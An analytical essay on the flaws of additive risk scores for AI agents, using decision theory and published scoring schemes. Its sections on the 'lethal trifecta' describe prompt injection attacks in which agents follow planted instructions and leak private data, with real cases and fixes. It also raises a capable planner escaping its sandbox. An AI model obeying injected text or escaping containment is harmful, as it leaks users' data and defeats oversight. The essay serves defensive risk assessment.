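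The OECD calls preferential independence "a very strong condition". For scales with few levels, which is what most agent schemes use, even that isn't sufficient. Bouyssou and Pirlot show this with two factors that have three levels each, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, $e$, $f$. Their ranking of the nine combinations passes every test of independence. It puts $af$ above $cd$, $bd$ above $ae$, and $ce$ above $bf$. If points existed, adding the inequalities for $bd$ and $ce$ would give

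$$v(b)+v(d)+v(c)+v(e) > v(a)+v(e)+v(b)+v(f)$$

and cancelling $b$ and $e$ would leave $v(c)+v(d) > v(a)+v(f)$. But the ranking has $af$ above $cd$, so no points can fit it.

Before an organisation adopts an additive formula, it can check directly whether any choice of points would reproduce its experts' judgements. Each judgement that one agent is riskier than another becomes an inequality between sums of unknown points, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, determines whether any set of points satisfies all the inequalities. If none does, the organisation has to change either the judgements or the formula.

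### A channel with nothing to send

The risk of leaking confidential data fails the test for adding scores. An example is an agent that reads a lot of untrusted content, where the only risk considered is that it sends private data to an outsider.

| | No outbound channel | Full outbound channel |
|---|---|---|
| **No private data** | No leak | No leak |
| **Full private data** | No leak | Leak possible |

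An outbound channel makes no difference for an agent without private data, so an additive score must assign the same points whether or not the agent has one. But the same points apply to agents with private data, for which the channel is decisive, so no set of points fits the table. The invented scheme would give planner Y and mail agent X the same three points for a full outbound channel, although Y has nothing confidential to send.

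OWASP justifies its agent factors with a combination of this sort. It compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. It also tells organisations reassessing a system to consider risks that its parts might create together but not alone. The factor sum can't represent these combined risks because it counts each factor separately.

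Adding scores can rank agents correctly even when some factors interact. Suppose each extra level on any factor made harm ten times as likely. The factors would then multiply each other's effects, but adding the levels would still rank agents correctly, because $10^2 \times 10^3 = 10^{2+3}$. More generally, Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that a product of positive numbers and the sum of their logarithms give the same ranking. This fails when the absence of one factor brings the risk to zero, since zero has no logarithm. A scheme could approximate zero risk by giving an agent without private data a very large negative score, but that would also lower the total of an agent that has no private data and can wire money.

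According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision analysts blame failures of independence on a poor choice of attributes. By that argument, the scheme should replace three of its six factors (private-data access, untrusted content and the outbound channel) with one, the ability to leak confidential data, and add its score to the rest. This might well restore independence, but the scheme would still need a rule for rating the new factor from the three it replaced.

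### Symptoms and causes

There is another argument for adding, which is that several imperfect measures of the same thing are better than one. Suppose a pupil sits five mathematics tests. The scores are symptoms of one underlying ability, which makes them reflective measures. da Silva Vieira and colleagues write each one as

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly test $i$ responds to it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average. Dropping one of the tests makes the result less precise, but it is still about the same ability. Supporters of additive scores can read correlated AI benchmarks in this way.

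Formative measures are separate causes or components of the thing measured. For these, da Silva Vieira and colleagues write

$$\eta = \sum_{i} \gamma_i x_i + \zeta$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the contribution of measure $i$ and $\zeta$ is whatever the measures leave out. Private-data access and an outbound channel are formative with respect to risk. If a company removes the channel, the risk of a leak falls, whereas losing a test paper doesn't make the pupil any worse at mathematics. Leaving private-data access out of the scheme would change what the total is about. Some factors could play both roles: good planning may be a symptom of general capability and also a cause of harm.

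Averaging scores does not cancel out rating errors when the scores measure separate causes of risk. If an assessor rates an agent's private-data access too low, an accurate rating of its memory does not correct the mistake.

Formative measures can sometimes be summed. Rent and food, for example, are separate components of a household's total spending, and adding them is clearly right. According to da Silva Vieira and colleagues, the distinction between formative and reflective measures concerns only how the measures relate to the thing measured. It doesn't determine whether the measures are correlated, and any combining rule can be used with either kind.

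Correlation doesn't show whether scores can be added, either. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) note that two indicators can depend on each other whether or not one can make up for the other. Hospital beds and hospital doctors tend to increase together, but extra beds are of little use without doctors. In *Step 6*, training material from the European Commission's research centre, Domínguez Torreiro and Caperna (2019) ask for interval-level data and advise against averaging unless correlations are strong enough, roughly 0.4 to 0.8. They warn that otherwise the result depends heavily on the builder's assumptions. Agent factors could easily fall outside that range. For example, a company might block outbound channels on just those agents that read confidential files, making the two factors negatively correlated.

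Adding scores for an agent is legitimate when each score is the expected loss from a different harm. If a firm expects mistaken payments to cost it €40,000 a year and leaked documents to cost it €60,000, it should expect to lose €100,000 a year from the two together. This holds even if the harms tend to happen at the same time, provided the firm doesn't count any loss twice. An outbound channel has no expected loss of its own, because the loss it can cause depends on what the agent can read.

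## How does a sum hide a dangerous combination?

An additive score can hide a dangerous combination because low scores on other factors offset the high scores that make it dangerous. An agent that can leak every confidential file it reads may still get a middling total because it has no memory and doesn't plan.

### Exchange rates between factors

da Silva Vieira and colleagues measure compensation with the marginal rate of substitution. This is the change in one score that makes up for a one-unit change in another and keeps the result the same. For a scoring formula $f$, the rate between factors $j$ and $k$ is

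$$\text{MRS}_{jk} = \frac{\partial f/\partial x_j}{\partial f/\partial x_k}$$

The numerator is how fast the score rises with factor $j$, and the denominator is how fast it rises with factor $k$. In an additive score these are just the two weights, so the rate is $w_j/w_k$ for every agent. In the invented six-factor scheme, the weights are equal, so the rate is 1. If a company raises an agent's outbound channel from 2 to 3, it can restore the old total by cutting memory from 3 to 2, or learning from 1 to 0. This works the same way whether the agent holds trade secrets or nothing.

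da Silva Vieira and colleagues call a formula with a constant rate fully compensatory. In a partially compensatory formula, offsetting is still possible but gets more expensive as a score gets worse. They call a formula non-compensatory if no improvement elsewhere can lift the result above the limit set by the weakest indicator. For a risk score, that working definition has to be turned upside down: no reduction elsewhere can bring the result below the level set by the worst factor. A veto has this effect.

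The decision theorist Peter Fishburn gave a stricter definition in 1976, under which a preference between two alternatives is non-compensatory if it depends only on which attributes favour each one, not on the size of the differences. Suppose agent A has more tools and more memory than agent B, but B has more autonomy. If A counts as riskier, then the agent with more tools and memory must count as riskier in every other pair with that split, however large the gap in autonomy.

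A simple majority vote among the factors satisfies Fishburn's definition, but it ties mail agent X with sandboxed planner Y, because each scores higher on three of the six factors. They would still tie if X's three high scores all fell from 3 to 2. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn of the same weakness in country rankings, where a country that scores very badly on one indicator can still win most of its comparisons.

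### Low scores in wellbeing, high scores in risk

The power mean is a family of formulas that covers the range from full compensation to none. With weights that add up to 1, it is

$$M_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ sets how much compensation the formula allows. At $p = 1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which is the additive score. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to low scores. The result approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $p$ approaches minus infinity. Values above 1 give more influence to high scores, and the result approaches the maximum as $p$ approaches infinity. The table applies the formula to two profiles with the same arithmetic mean.

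| Formula | $p$ | Balanced profile (0.5, 0.5) | Lopsided profile (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | → −∞ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | → 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Maximum | → ∞ | 0.5 | 1 |

The two profiles come from da Silva Vieira and colleagues, who use them to describe countries. They want the lopsided country to score lower because, in their view of human needs, a high income doesn't make up for terrible health. They therefore recommend exponents below 1 for combining things that can't replace each other. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for instance, uses the geometric mean.

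Applying wellbeing formulas unchanged to risk scores can make the problem worse. Those formulas are meant to keep high scores from hiding a low one, but in a risk score the danger is that low scores will hide a high one. For example, if an agent had the worst possible score on one hazard and zero on an unrelated one, the geometric mean would give it a total risk of zero.

The counterpart for risk is an exponent above 1. The substitution rate for the whole family is

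$$\text{MRS}_{jk} = \frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{x_k}{x_j}\right)^{1-p}$$

With $p = 2$ and equal weights, offsetting a small rise in factor $j$ takes a cut in factor $k$ about $x_j/x_k$ times as large. If factor $j$ is at 0.9 and factor $k$ is at 0.3, a rise of 0.01 in $j$ takes a cut of about 0.03 in $k$ to offset. Other indices also need to be reversed when lower values are better. The Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, used in Italian official statistics, normally subtracts a penalty for uneven scores from the mean, but in this case it adds the penalty.

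### What happens when X loses its outbound channel?

Mail agent X has three high scores, for private-data access, exposure to untrusted content and outbound channel. Together, these properties form a harm pathway, the chain of conditions that must hold for a particular harm to occur. An attacker sends the manager an email containing instructions for the agent. X reads the email, follows the instructions, gathers confidential messages and sends them to the attacker.

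Agent Z lacks the outbound channel, so it can't complete the last step. Removing the channel prevents the leak but leaves Z in tier 2, with the same required controls as X.

The opposite change, in which the company starts with Z and later lets it send its own replies, is more worrying. This completes the pathway, but the total rises only from 6 to 9, the highest total in tier 2, so the agent gets no new safeguards. Giving Z full memory instead would also have raised the total to 9. Both versions score 0.50, although only the one that sends its own replies can send a confidential document to a stranger.

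X is in tier 2 only because it scores zero for planning, memory and learning. One point on any of these would put it in tier 3. But the attack doesn't need them, because it takes only one email and one session, and the attacker supplies the plan.

A company could avoid the gap by including protection against leaks in the tier 2 controls. Every agent with 5 to 9 points would then have these safeguards, including Z, which can't cause a leak.

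### The lethal trifecta

X combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named the lethal trifecta in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The combination is dangerous because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in other text they read. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent may be able to give it orders, an attack that Willison named prompt injection. When an agent meets all three conditions, the attacker can order it to fetch private data and send that data out.

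None of the three capabilities is unusual by itself, and a single tool can supply more than one. An email tool gives an agent both confidential messages and text written by strangers. Willison describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three. It let an agent read public issues, which an attacker could have written, read private code, and publish changes that could contain that code.

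By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported such holes, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. Willison's running collection, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, covers later cases. In one from September 2025, security researchers got Salesforce's Agentforce to leak details of sales leads by putting malicious instructions in a public enquiry form. The data left in a request for an image.

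These demonstrations by researchers show that the pathway works, but not how often criminals use it. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet had millions of dollars stolen this way. But attackers are at least trying, since researchers at Google and Forcepoint have found instructions for AI agents hidden in ordinary web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

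The repairs support the idea that the conditions work together. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed these holes by closing the outbound channel. Salesforce, for example, restricted the links its agent could generate to trusted addresses. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits ChatGPT's outbound requests and doesn't try to keep malicious instructions from reaching it. OpenAI's security chief acknowledged that users lose some functionality in this mode. In the six-factor scheme, completely closing the outbound channel lowers the score by three points, the same as wiping the agent's memory.

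An outbound channel is also easy to miss. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. The messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, and data could leak when the user opened them. An assessor might well have scored this channel 0, because emailing the user sounds safe.

Newer models may be much harder to trick. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models working as coding agents in a protected mode, and none succeeded. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he wanted more independent confirmation. A month earlier, he had described how a researcher got Claude's chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by leading it through a series of links. Anthropic fixed this by removing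 the assistant's ability to follow links in pages it had fetched, which again blocked the route for sending data out.

If the resistance holds up, the pathway has a fourth condition, that the agent obeys the attacker. The problem for additive scores would remain. An agent that never obeys strangers is safe from this attack even if it fully meets the other three conditions. But if the scheme added "obeys strangers" as a seventh factor, that agent would score 0 on it and keep its other points, so its total would stay the same.

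### Why does the harmless planner outrank X?

Planner Y can't take part in a leak, but it is one tier above X because it gets nine of its ten points for planning, memory and learning.

Doubts about the sandbox are reasonable, but they don't support that ranking, because Y gets the same nine points for planning, memory and learning however strong its sandbox is. Willison remarks that the strongest models have been astonishingly good at getting through firewalls when they trust the instructions they are following. A capable planner might therefore find a way out that its assessor didn't know about and do some other kind of harm outside. That risk comes from combining a good planner with a weak sandbox.

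Changing the exponent of the power mean doesn't help either, because no exponent can put X above Y when the weights are equal. X and Y each have three full scores, and Y also has a score of 1 on a factor where X has 0. With equal weights, it makes no difference which factors have the full scores. With $p = 2$, X scores 0.71 and Y scores 0.72. The geometric mean and the minimum give both of them 0, and the maximum gives both of them 1.

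The result changes if the formula covers only the three factors in the leak pathway. The minimum of those three, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 for X and 0 for both Y and Z. A low score within a pathway does offset high ones, because the pathway needs every factor. The full sum is wrong because low scores outside the pathway also offset high scores within it. Choosing an exponent therefore requires first working out which factors belong together.

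### Full autonomy in the second-lowest tier

Wang and colleagues' Agency-Risk Index has the same weakness. An agent with full marks for autonomy and none for adaptability or continuity scores 0.33, which puts it in the second-lowest tier. Under the criteria in their appendix, such an agent creates its own goals, discovers new resources, delegates work to other agents, makes every decision itself and reports only afterwards.

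A much more limited agent can get the same 0.33 by scoring 1 on each of the twelve criteria. It follows fixed plans of two or three steps, adjusts settings within goals set by someone else, and needs approval before any external action. An agent with full marks on everything except decision authority scores 33/36, or 0.92, which puts it in the top tier even though a human has to approve everything it does.

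These profiles are extreme, and real agents may not fit them. An agent that revises its plans as it goes would probably earn a point or two for adaptability. But the fully autonomous agent could gain six points on the other two dimensions and stay in the same tier, with a score of exactly 0.50.

Wang and colleagues suggest that when an agent breaks a rule, the organisation should consider the setting as well as the agent's tier before deciding how firmly to intervene. The setting includes how much money is at stake and whether the damage is reversible. This could compensate for a wrong classification once someone has noticed a problem. However, agents in lower tiers get less frequent monitoring and fewer supervision mechanisms, so their problems may take longer to notice.

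### One factor sum, 8,953 profiles

With ten agent factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1, OWASP's AIVSS allows $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ profiles, but their sums can take only 21 values, from 0 to 10 in steps of a half. The number of profiles with a given sum is a coefficient in the expansion of

$$(1 + x + x^2)^{10}$$

where the power of $x$ counts half-points. The coefficient of $x^{10}$ is 8,953, so that many profiles, about 15% of the total, share a factor sum of 5.0. OWASP doesn't publish this count, which follows from its rating scale.

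Many of those profiles have little in common. OWASP's guidance lists autonomy, tools and control through natural language as the factors with the most influence on the risk of tool misuse. Among the 8,953 profiles, 161 have a full rating on all three factors and another 161 have a zero on all three. The formula gives both groups the same uplift.

OWASP's example of an agent that emails the contents of a database to a competitor illustrates the problem. OWASP gives the underlying flaw a CVSS score of 8.0, or High, and argues that the agent makes it Critical. With a factor sum of 5.0, the default threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the calculation is

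$$8.0 + (10 - 8.0)\times\frac{5.0}{10}\times 0.97 = 8.97$$

which rounds to 9.0, or Critical. An agent with full ratings for autonomy, tools, language, context and self-modification, and zeros elsewhere, gets this result. So does an agent with the opposite ratings. By OWASP's rubric, that second agent has at most read-only tools, and a human approves everything it commits. The same flaw is Critical in both.

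Assessors can correct part of this before they reach the factor sum. OWASP tells them to judge a flaw's impact on other systems by everything the agent can reach, which should raise the CVSS score of the agent with powerful tools. But this correction leaves the factor sum unchanged and depends on the assessor spotting the combination.

### How a harmless agent lowers the score

An average can also go wrong because adding an item can lower it. SaaS Agent Security, a product that monitors agents in companies' cloud software, has this problem when it scores an agent that delegates work to others. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations*, the product gives each agent 100 points for every critical risk it detects, 50 for a high one, 25 for a medium one and 10 for a low one. A total of 25 makes the agent Medium, 75 makes it High and 150 makes it Critical.

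Within one agent, detecting another risk can only raise the total. For a parent agent, which coordinates several child agents, the product adds the average of the children's scores to the parent's own score. The first and third rows below are the company's examples. The other rows show the same formula applied after adding children with no detected risks.

| Parent's own score | Children's scores | Calculation | Parent's final score |
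|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70, 100, 10 | 25 + 180/3 | 85 (High) |
| 25 | 70, 100, 10, 0 | 25 + 180/4 | 70 (Medium) |
| 0 | 150, 160 | 0 + 310/2 | 155 (Critical) |
| 0 | 150, 160, 0, 0, 0 | 0 + 310/5 | 62 (Medium) |

The harmless children don't make the risky ones safer, and the parent can still delegate work to all of them. With eleven harmless children, the parent in the last row would score 24 and count as Low, even though it would still be in charge of two Critical agents. A developer could get the same effect by splitting one trivial child into several.

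Palo Alto Networks guards against this kind of dilution in a separate score for whole platforms. There it uses a weighted average in which a Critical agent has a weight of 64, a High one 16, a Medium one 4 and a Low one 1. One of its examples is a platform with two Critical agents that average 180 points and 300 Low agents with 10 points each. The company's page gives a result of 141.6, or High, but the inputs it lists don't produce that figure:

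$$\frac{2\times180\times64 + 300\times10\times1}{2\times64 + 300\times1} = \frac{26{,}040}{428} \approx 60.8$$

The platform is therefore Medium under the company's own formula. Without the 300 Low agents, it would score 180, which is Critical. The heavy weights slow the dilution, but enough harmless agents will still lower the score.

### Is it enough to publish the profile?

The obvious remedy is to show the separate scores next to the total, so that nobody has to rely on one number. On Palo Alto Networks' dashboard, for example, a user who sees a mild score for a platform can look up its individual agents. For wellbeing, da Silva Vieira and colleagues similarly recommend that any headline number summarise a set of visible indicators rather than replace it.

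da Silva Vieira and colleagues also ran a comparison that suggests when a total does little harm. They ranked ten fictitious countries by 17 methods and checked how closely each ranking matched that of the arithmetic mean, where a correlation of 1 means the same order. For 13 of the 16 other methods, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.99. The two countries with deliberately extreme profiles moved most. One, with the worst environmental scores and good social ones, came eighth by the arithmetic mean, sixth by pairwise comparison and joint last by the geometric mean. They conclude that the simplest transparent formula is adequate if the indicators mostly rise together and the ranking is stable.

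We can't tell from ten invented countries how often agents have lopsided profiles. But a company can make an agent's profile lopsided just by changing its permissions, as it does when it lets Z send mail. The choice of formula affects where lopsided agents place more than it affects other agents.

*Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) proposes publishing an interval instead of a single score. One end allows full compensation and the other allows none, so a wide interval indicates uneven scores. A simple version for risk would run from the mean to the maximum, giving 0.50 to 1 for X, 0.56 to 1 for Y and 0.33 to 1 for Z. Z has the widest interval, and so the strongest warning, even though it can't leak anything.

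The full profile distinguishes X from Z if it includes the relevant factors. The twelve criteria of Wang and colleagues' index don't cover how confidential the agent's data is, who can supply the text it reads or where it can send data, so publishing all twelve ratings would not reveal the trifecta. OWASP tells assessors to check which factors caused a large uplift, but it requires them to report only the final score and makes recording the factor sum optional. Even with the factor sum, a later reader could not tell which of the 8,953 profiles an agent had.

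Someone also has to act on the profile. Publishing it may well be enough if a committee reviews a few dozen agents, knows which combinations to look for and can overrule the calculated tier. The profile has no effect if software assigns the tier from the total and the controls follow automatically. In that case, the company would need a rule that checks for the combination directly, as Meta's Rule of Two does.

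## How much do the weights decide?

Changing the weights in an additive score can fix a particular ranking. For example, raising the weights on private data, untrusted content and outbound channels would put mail agent X above sandboxed planner Y. But a factor's influence also depends on how much agents differ on it and on which other factors rise with it. Often no sensible set of weights gives every factor the influence the score's builder intended.

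### What a weight does

People who build scores use "weight" to mean either the relative importance of an indicator or the trade-off between indicators. Kovacic lists both senses in *Weighting methods*, training material from the European Commission's research centre. In an additive score, a weight sets only the trade-off.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a common but confusing way of choosing weights. Each expert divides 100 tokens among the factors, giving more to those that seem more important. If a panel gives autonomy 40 tokens and memory 10, it probably means that autonomy matters four times as much. But the formula uses the tokens as trade-off rates, so one step less autonomy makes up for four steps more memory.

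The trade-off between factors also depends on how the builder rescales them. In the earlier min-max scaling example, adding an agent with 102 tools cuts the value of each extra tool from 1/20 of the tool scale to 1/100. It then takes five times as many tools to offset one step of memory, even though the weight on tools stays the same.

### The dean's example

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, and gives each score a weight of one third. She then calculates the squared correlation between each score and the total, which is the share of the variation in the total that a straight-line relationship with that score accounts for.

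Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publications has a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1. The squared correlation is then 7/9, or 0.78, for publications and 1/9, or 0.11, for each of the others. The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but its formula gives 1/9. Publications has seven times the influence of teaching, although their weights are equal.

The dean can remove this problem by rescaling all three scores to the same variance, but correlation between the scores can still make their influence unequal. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two, so teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications. This happens because staff who score well on teaching tend to score well on administration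 too, so the two scores push the total in the same direction.

The relationship between a score and the total need not be a straight line, so Paruolo and colleagues use a more general measure, the main effect:

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E[y \mid x_i]\big)}{V(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the total, $x_i$ is the score on factor $i$, $E$ is an average and $V$ is a variance. To apply this to agents, we group them by their score on the factor, take the average total in each group, and compare the variation in those averages with the variation in the totals. If the average total is the same at every level of memory, memory has a main effect of 0. A main effect of 0.8 means that holding the factor fixed would, on average, remove 80% of the variance in the totals. When the relationship between the factor and the total is linear, the main effect equals their squared correlation.

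### Six indices

Paruolo and colleagues calculated main effects for six published indices. They paired each factor with one that has the highest weight, then compared the ratio of the two weights with the ratio of the two main effects. Their discrepancy measure is the largest difference between these ratios for any factor. A value of 0 means that relative influence matches relative weight throughout.

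| Index | Weights | Main effects | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.33 each | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | 0.20 each | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking | 0.10 or 0.20 | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.63 |
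| Sustainable Society Index | 0.14 or 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.91 |

The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a third as much weight as income, but the two had almost the same influence. In the Times Higher Education ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only 9% of the influence, when the main effects are rescaled to add up to 100%. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, but holding sustainable use of resources constant would remove roughly two-thirds of the variance in the index, and holding sustainable world constant would remove less than a tenth.

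The 2010 Human Development Index was well balanced because its three components had similar variances and correlations. Paruolo and colleagues found that a plain average would have been just as balanced as the geometric mean the index had switched to.

### Why new weights often fail

Paruolo and colleagues also worked backwards from the influence a builder wants to the weights that would produce it. For straight-line relationships, exactly one set of weights does this:

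$$\mathbf{w}^{*}=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{g}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{g}}$$

$\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances, and $\mathbf{g}$ lists the targets. If $z_i^2$ is the influence the builder wants for factor $i$ relative to factor 1, then $g_i$ is $z_i$ times the ratio of the two factors' standard deviations. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

In the dean's correlated case, this formula gives publications a weight of 0.46 and the other two 0.27 each, which makes all three equally influential. Suppose she wants administration to have a quarter of the influence of teaching. Even with a weight of zero, administration has $0.7^2 = 0.49$ times the influence of teaching, because staff who teach well also tend to score well on administration. Only a negative weight would bring its influence down to a quarter, and staff would then lose marks for doing administrative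 work.

Real indices also have this problem. Paruolo and colleagues applied the formula to the five indices that use weighted averages, and four of them needed at least one negative weight to meet their targets. In a risk score, a negative weight could make an agent with more memory look safer. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where raising the weight on "sustainable world" from 0.29 to 0.41 and adjusting the other weights would have met the targets.

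In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) developed tools to find out when new weights can help. They split each main effect into a part from the factor itself and a part from its correlation with other factors. To do this, they predict the factor from all the others, keep only what the prediction misses, and measure how much of the total's variance that remainder explains. If it explains little, changing the factor's weight may have very little effect.

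Becker and colleagues then used a computer to search for the weights that bring each factor's influence closest to its target. The Resource Governance Index, which rates how 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining, gives reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. Reporting practices had only 30% of the influence. The search could meet the targets exactly, but only with a weight of 1.30 on reporting practices and −0.46 on safeguards. When they ruled out negative weights, almost all the weight went to reporting practices and the other three components got zero. Those weights still missed the targets, and they moved South Africa down 31 places.

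The search worked much better on an index of how well landscapes retain water, whose five factors are only weakly correlated. With equal weights of 0.20, slope had three times the influence of groundwater storage. The search found weights, ranging from 0.10 to 0.29, that made all five factors equally influential. The same might be possible for an agent score if its factors are mostly unrelated, but its builder would have to check them on real agents.

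### The factor that never varies

OWASP's AIVSS 0.8 gives its ten agent factors equal weight. It doesn't report how much each factor influences the factor sum, but its ten worked examples include every rating, which is enough to calculate each factor's squared correlation with the sum.

| Factor | Full / Partial / None | Squared correlation with factor sum |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language control | 7 / 1 / 2 | 0.36 |
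| Use of context | 8 / 0 / 2 | 0.35 |
| Changing identity | 5 / 2 / 3 | 0.19 |
| Autonomy | 9 / 1 / 0 | 0.15 |
| Interaction with other agents | 6 / 3 / 1 | 0.12 |
| Tools | 7 / 2 / 1 | 0.11 |
| Memory | 4 / 5 / 1 | 0.03 |
| Self-modification | 3 / 4 / 3 | 0.00 |
| Non-determinism | 7 / 3 / 0 | 0.00 |
| Opacity | 10 / 0 / 0 | 0 (never varies) |

Opacity gets a full rating in every example, so it doesn't contribute to the differences between factor sums. Autonomy gets a full rating in nine examples, so its 0.15 depends entirely on the tenth.

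OWASP chose these examples to illustrate different risks, so they are not a sample of real agents. Opacity ratings would vary at a company that fully logs only some of its agents, because the rubric gives 0 for full traceability. The identical ratings may also reflect how OWASP applied its rubric. The rubric defines opacity by how well people can trace the agent's decisions, but in the poisoned library example, OWASP justifies the full rating by saying that the malicious library is hard to tell from the real one.

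A factor that never varies can still determine an agent's tier. Adding a point to every agent's score leaves their ranking unchanged but can push some of them over a cut-off. If opacity were 0 in all ten examples, two flaws would drop a band. The score for a water-treatment agent that acts on false data would fall from 9.2 to 8.9, or from Critical to High, and the score for the assistant that an attacker gradually steers away from its goal would fall from 7.1 to 6.3, or from High to Medium. The main effect is therefore a good guide to which factors most affect a ranking, but a tiering scheme also needs a direct test of which factors move agents between tiers.

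### Double counting and equal weights

Natural-language control and use of context get the same rating in nine of the ten examples, and their correlation is 0.93. If they describe one underlying property, the scheme counts it twice. Replacing the two ratings with their average and dividing the new factor sum by nine instead of ten lowers the gradual-steering flaw's score from 7.1 to 6.8, which moves it into the Medium band. The other nine flaws stay in their bands.

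The rubric's wording is better evidence of double counting than correlation alone, since separate causes of harm can also be correlated. To get a full rating for use of context, an agent must use broad signals from its surroundings to "drive autonomous decisions". Such an agent already has autonomy, which the scheme scores separately.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the builder still decides how finely to divide the factors. Suppose the invented six-factor scheme split "outbound channel" into "can send email" and "can make web requests", scored each from 0 to 3, and still weighted all seven factors equally. If mail agent X scored 3 on both, its total would be 12/21, or 0.57, and it would move up to tier 3. Planner Y would score 10/21, or 0.48, and move down to tier 2.

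*Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2019) describes equal weights as simple but less robust than weights from statistical methods. One such method, principal component analysis, can pick the weights that make the totals vary as much as possible. This would be a poor way to set weights for risk. It would give opacity a weight of zero in OWASP's ten examples because every agent has the full rating for it, but untraceable decisions are no less of a problem when all the agents make them.

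### AG-03 and the top tier

Narayanan and Nagaraj's Degree of Autonomy score makes it possible to work out exactly how much one weight decides. With $a$ as the weight on impact times autonomy and $T$ as the capped tool points, the score is

$$R = a\,(I\times A) + (1-a)\,T$$

Narayanan and Nagaraj set $a$ to 0.6. The product can reach 50 and tool points only 20, so the product can change the score far more than a 60:40 split suggests. Across their 17 agents, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.98 for the product and 0.42 for tool points.

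The highest possible score is $50a + 20(1-a)$, or $20 + 30a$. The top tier starts at 75% of that, so its cut-off is $15 + 22.5a$ and moves with the weight. AG-03, which reports on the bank's capital, has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and 12.5 tool points. Its distance from the cut-off is

$$\begin{aligned}
R - \text{cut-off} &= 40a + 12.5(1-a) - (15 + 22.5a)\\
&= 5a - 2.5
\end{aligned}$$

AG-03 is therefore in the top tier only if $a$ is at least 0.5. At the published weight of 0.6, it clears the cut-off by half a point, and the other three agents in the top tier clear it by more. The last column shows what happens if a bank writes the current cut-off of 28.5 into its policy and doesn't update it when the weight changes.

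| Agent | $I \times A$ | Tool points | Distance from cut-off | Lowest $a$ for top tier | Lowest $a$ with cut-off fixed at 28.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-01, trade execution | 50 | 13 | $14.5a - 2$ | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| AG-04, portfolio risk | 45 | 12 | $10.5a - 3$ | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| AG-02, credit decisions | 50 | 9.5 | $18a - 5.5$ | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| AG-03, capital reporting | 40 | 12.5 | $5a - 2.5$ | 0.50 | 0.58 |

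With a weight of 0.45, AG-03 would drop to the middle tier without any change in the agent, and the bank would need at least 200 samples of its reasoning instead of 500.

The weight also affects AG-17, the read-only indexer with 60 tools. It stays in the bottom tier only if $a$ is above 0.4. At 0.4 or below, its harmless tools lift it into the middle tier, and below about 0.12 they lift it into the top tier.

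The other 12 agents keep their tiers for every value of $a$ between 0 and 1. Most of them score high on both parts of the formula, low on both, or in the middle on both, so the weighting makes little difference.

### How often does an agent stay in its tier?

A builder can run this kind of check on every doubtful choice at once. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed two methods for testing the reliability of country rankings. Uncertainty analysis recalculates the index many times with different plausible choices and records how much the results vary. Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choices cause the variation. The choices can include the weights, the rule for combining scores, the treatment of missing data and whether to include a particular factor.

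Testing changes one at a time can miss a tier move, because two changes that each leave an agent in its tier can move it when combined. If the bank lowers $a$ from 0.6 to 0.55 and lets the cut-off move with it, AG-03 stays in the top tier. It also stays there if the bank fixes the cut-off at 28.5 and keeps $a$ at 0.6. If the bank lowers $a$ to 0.55 and fixes the cut-off at 28.5, AG-03 scores 27.6 and drops a tier.

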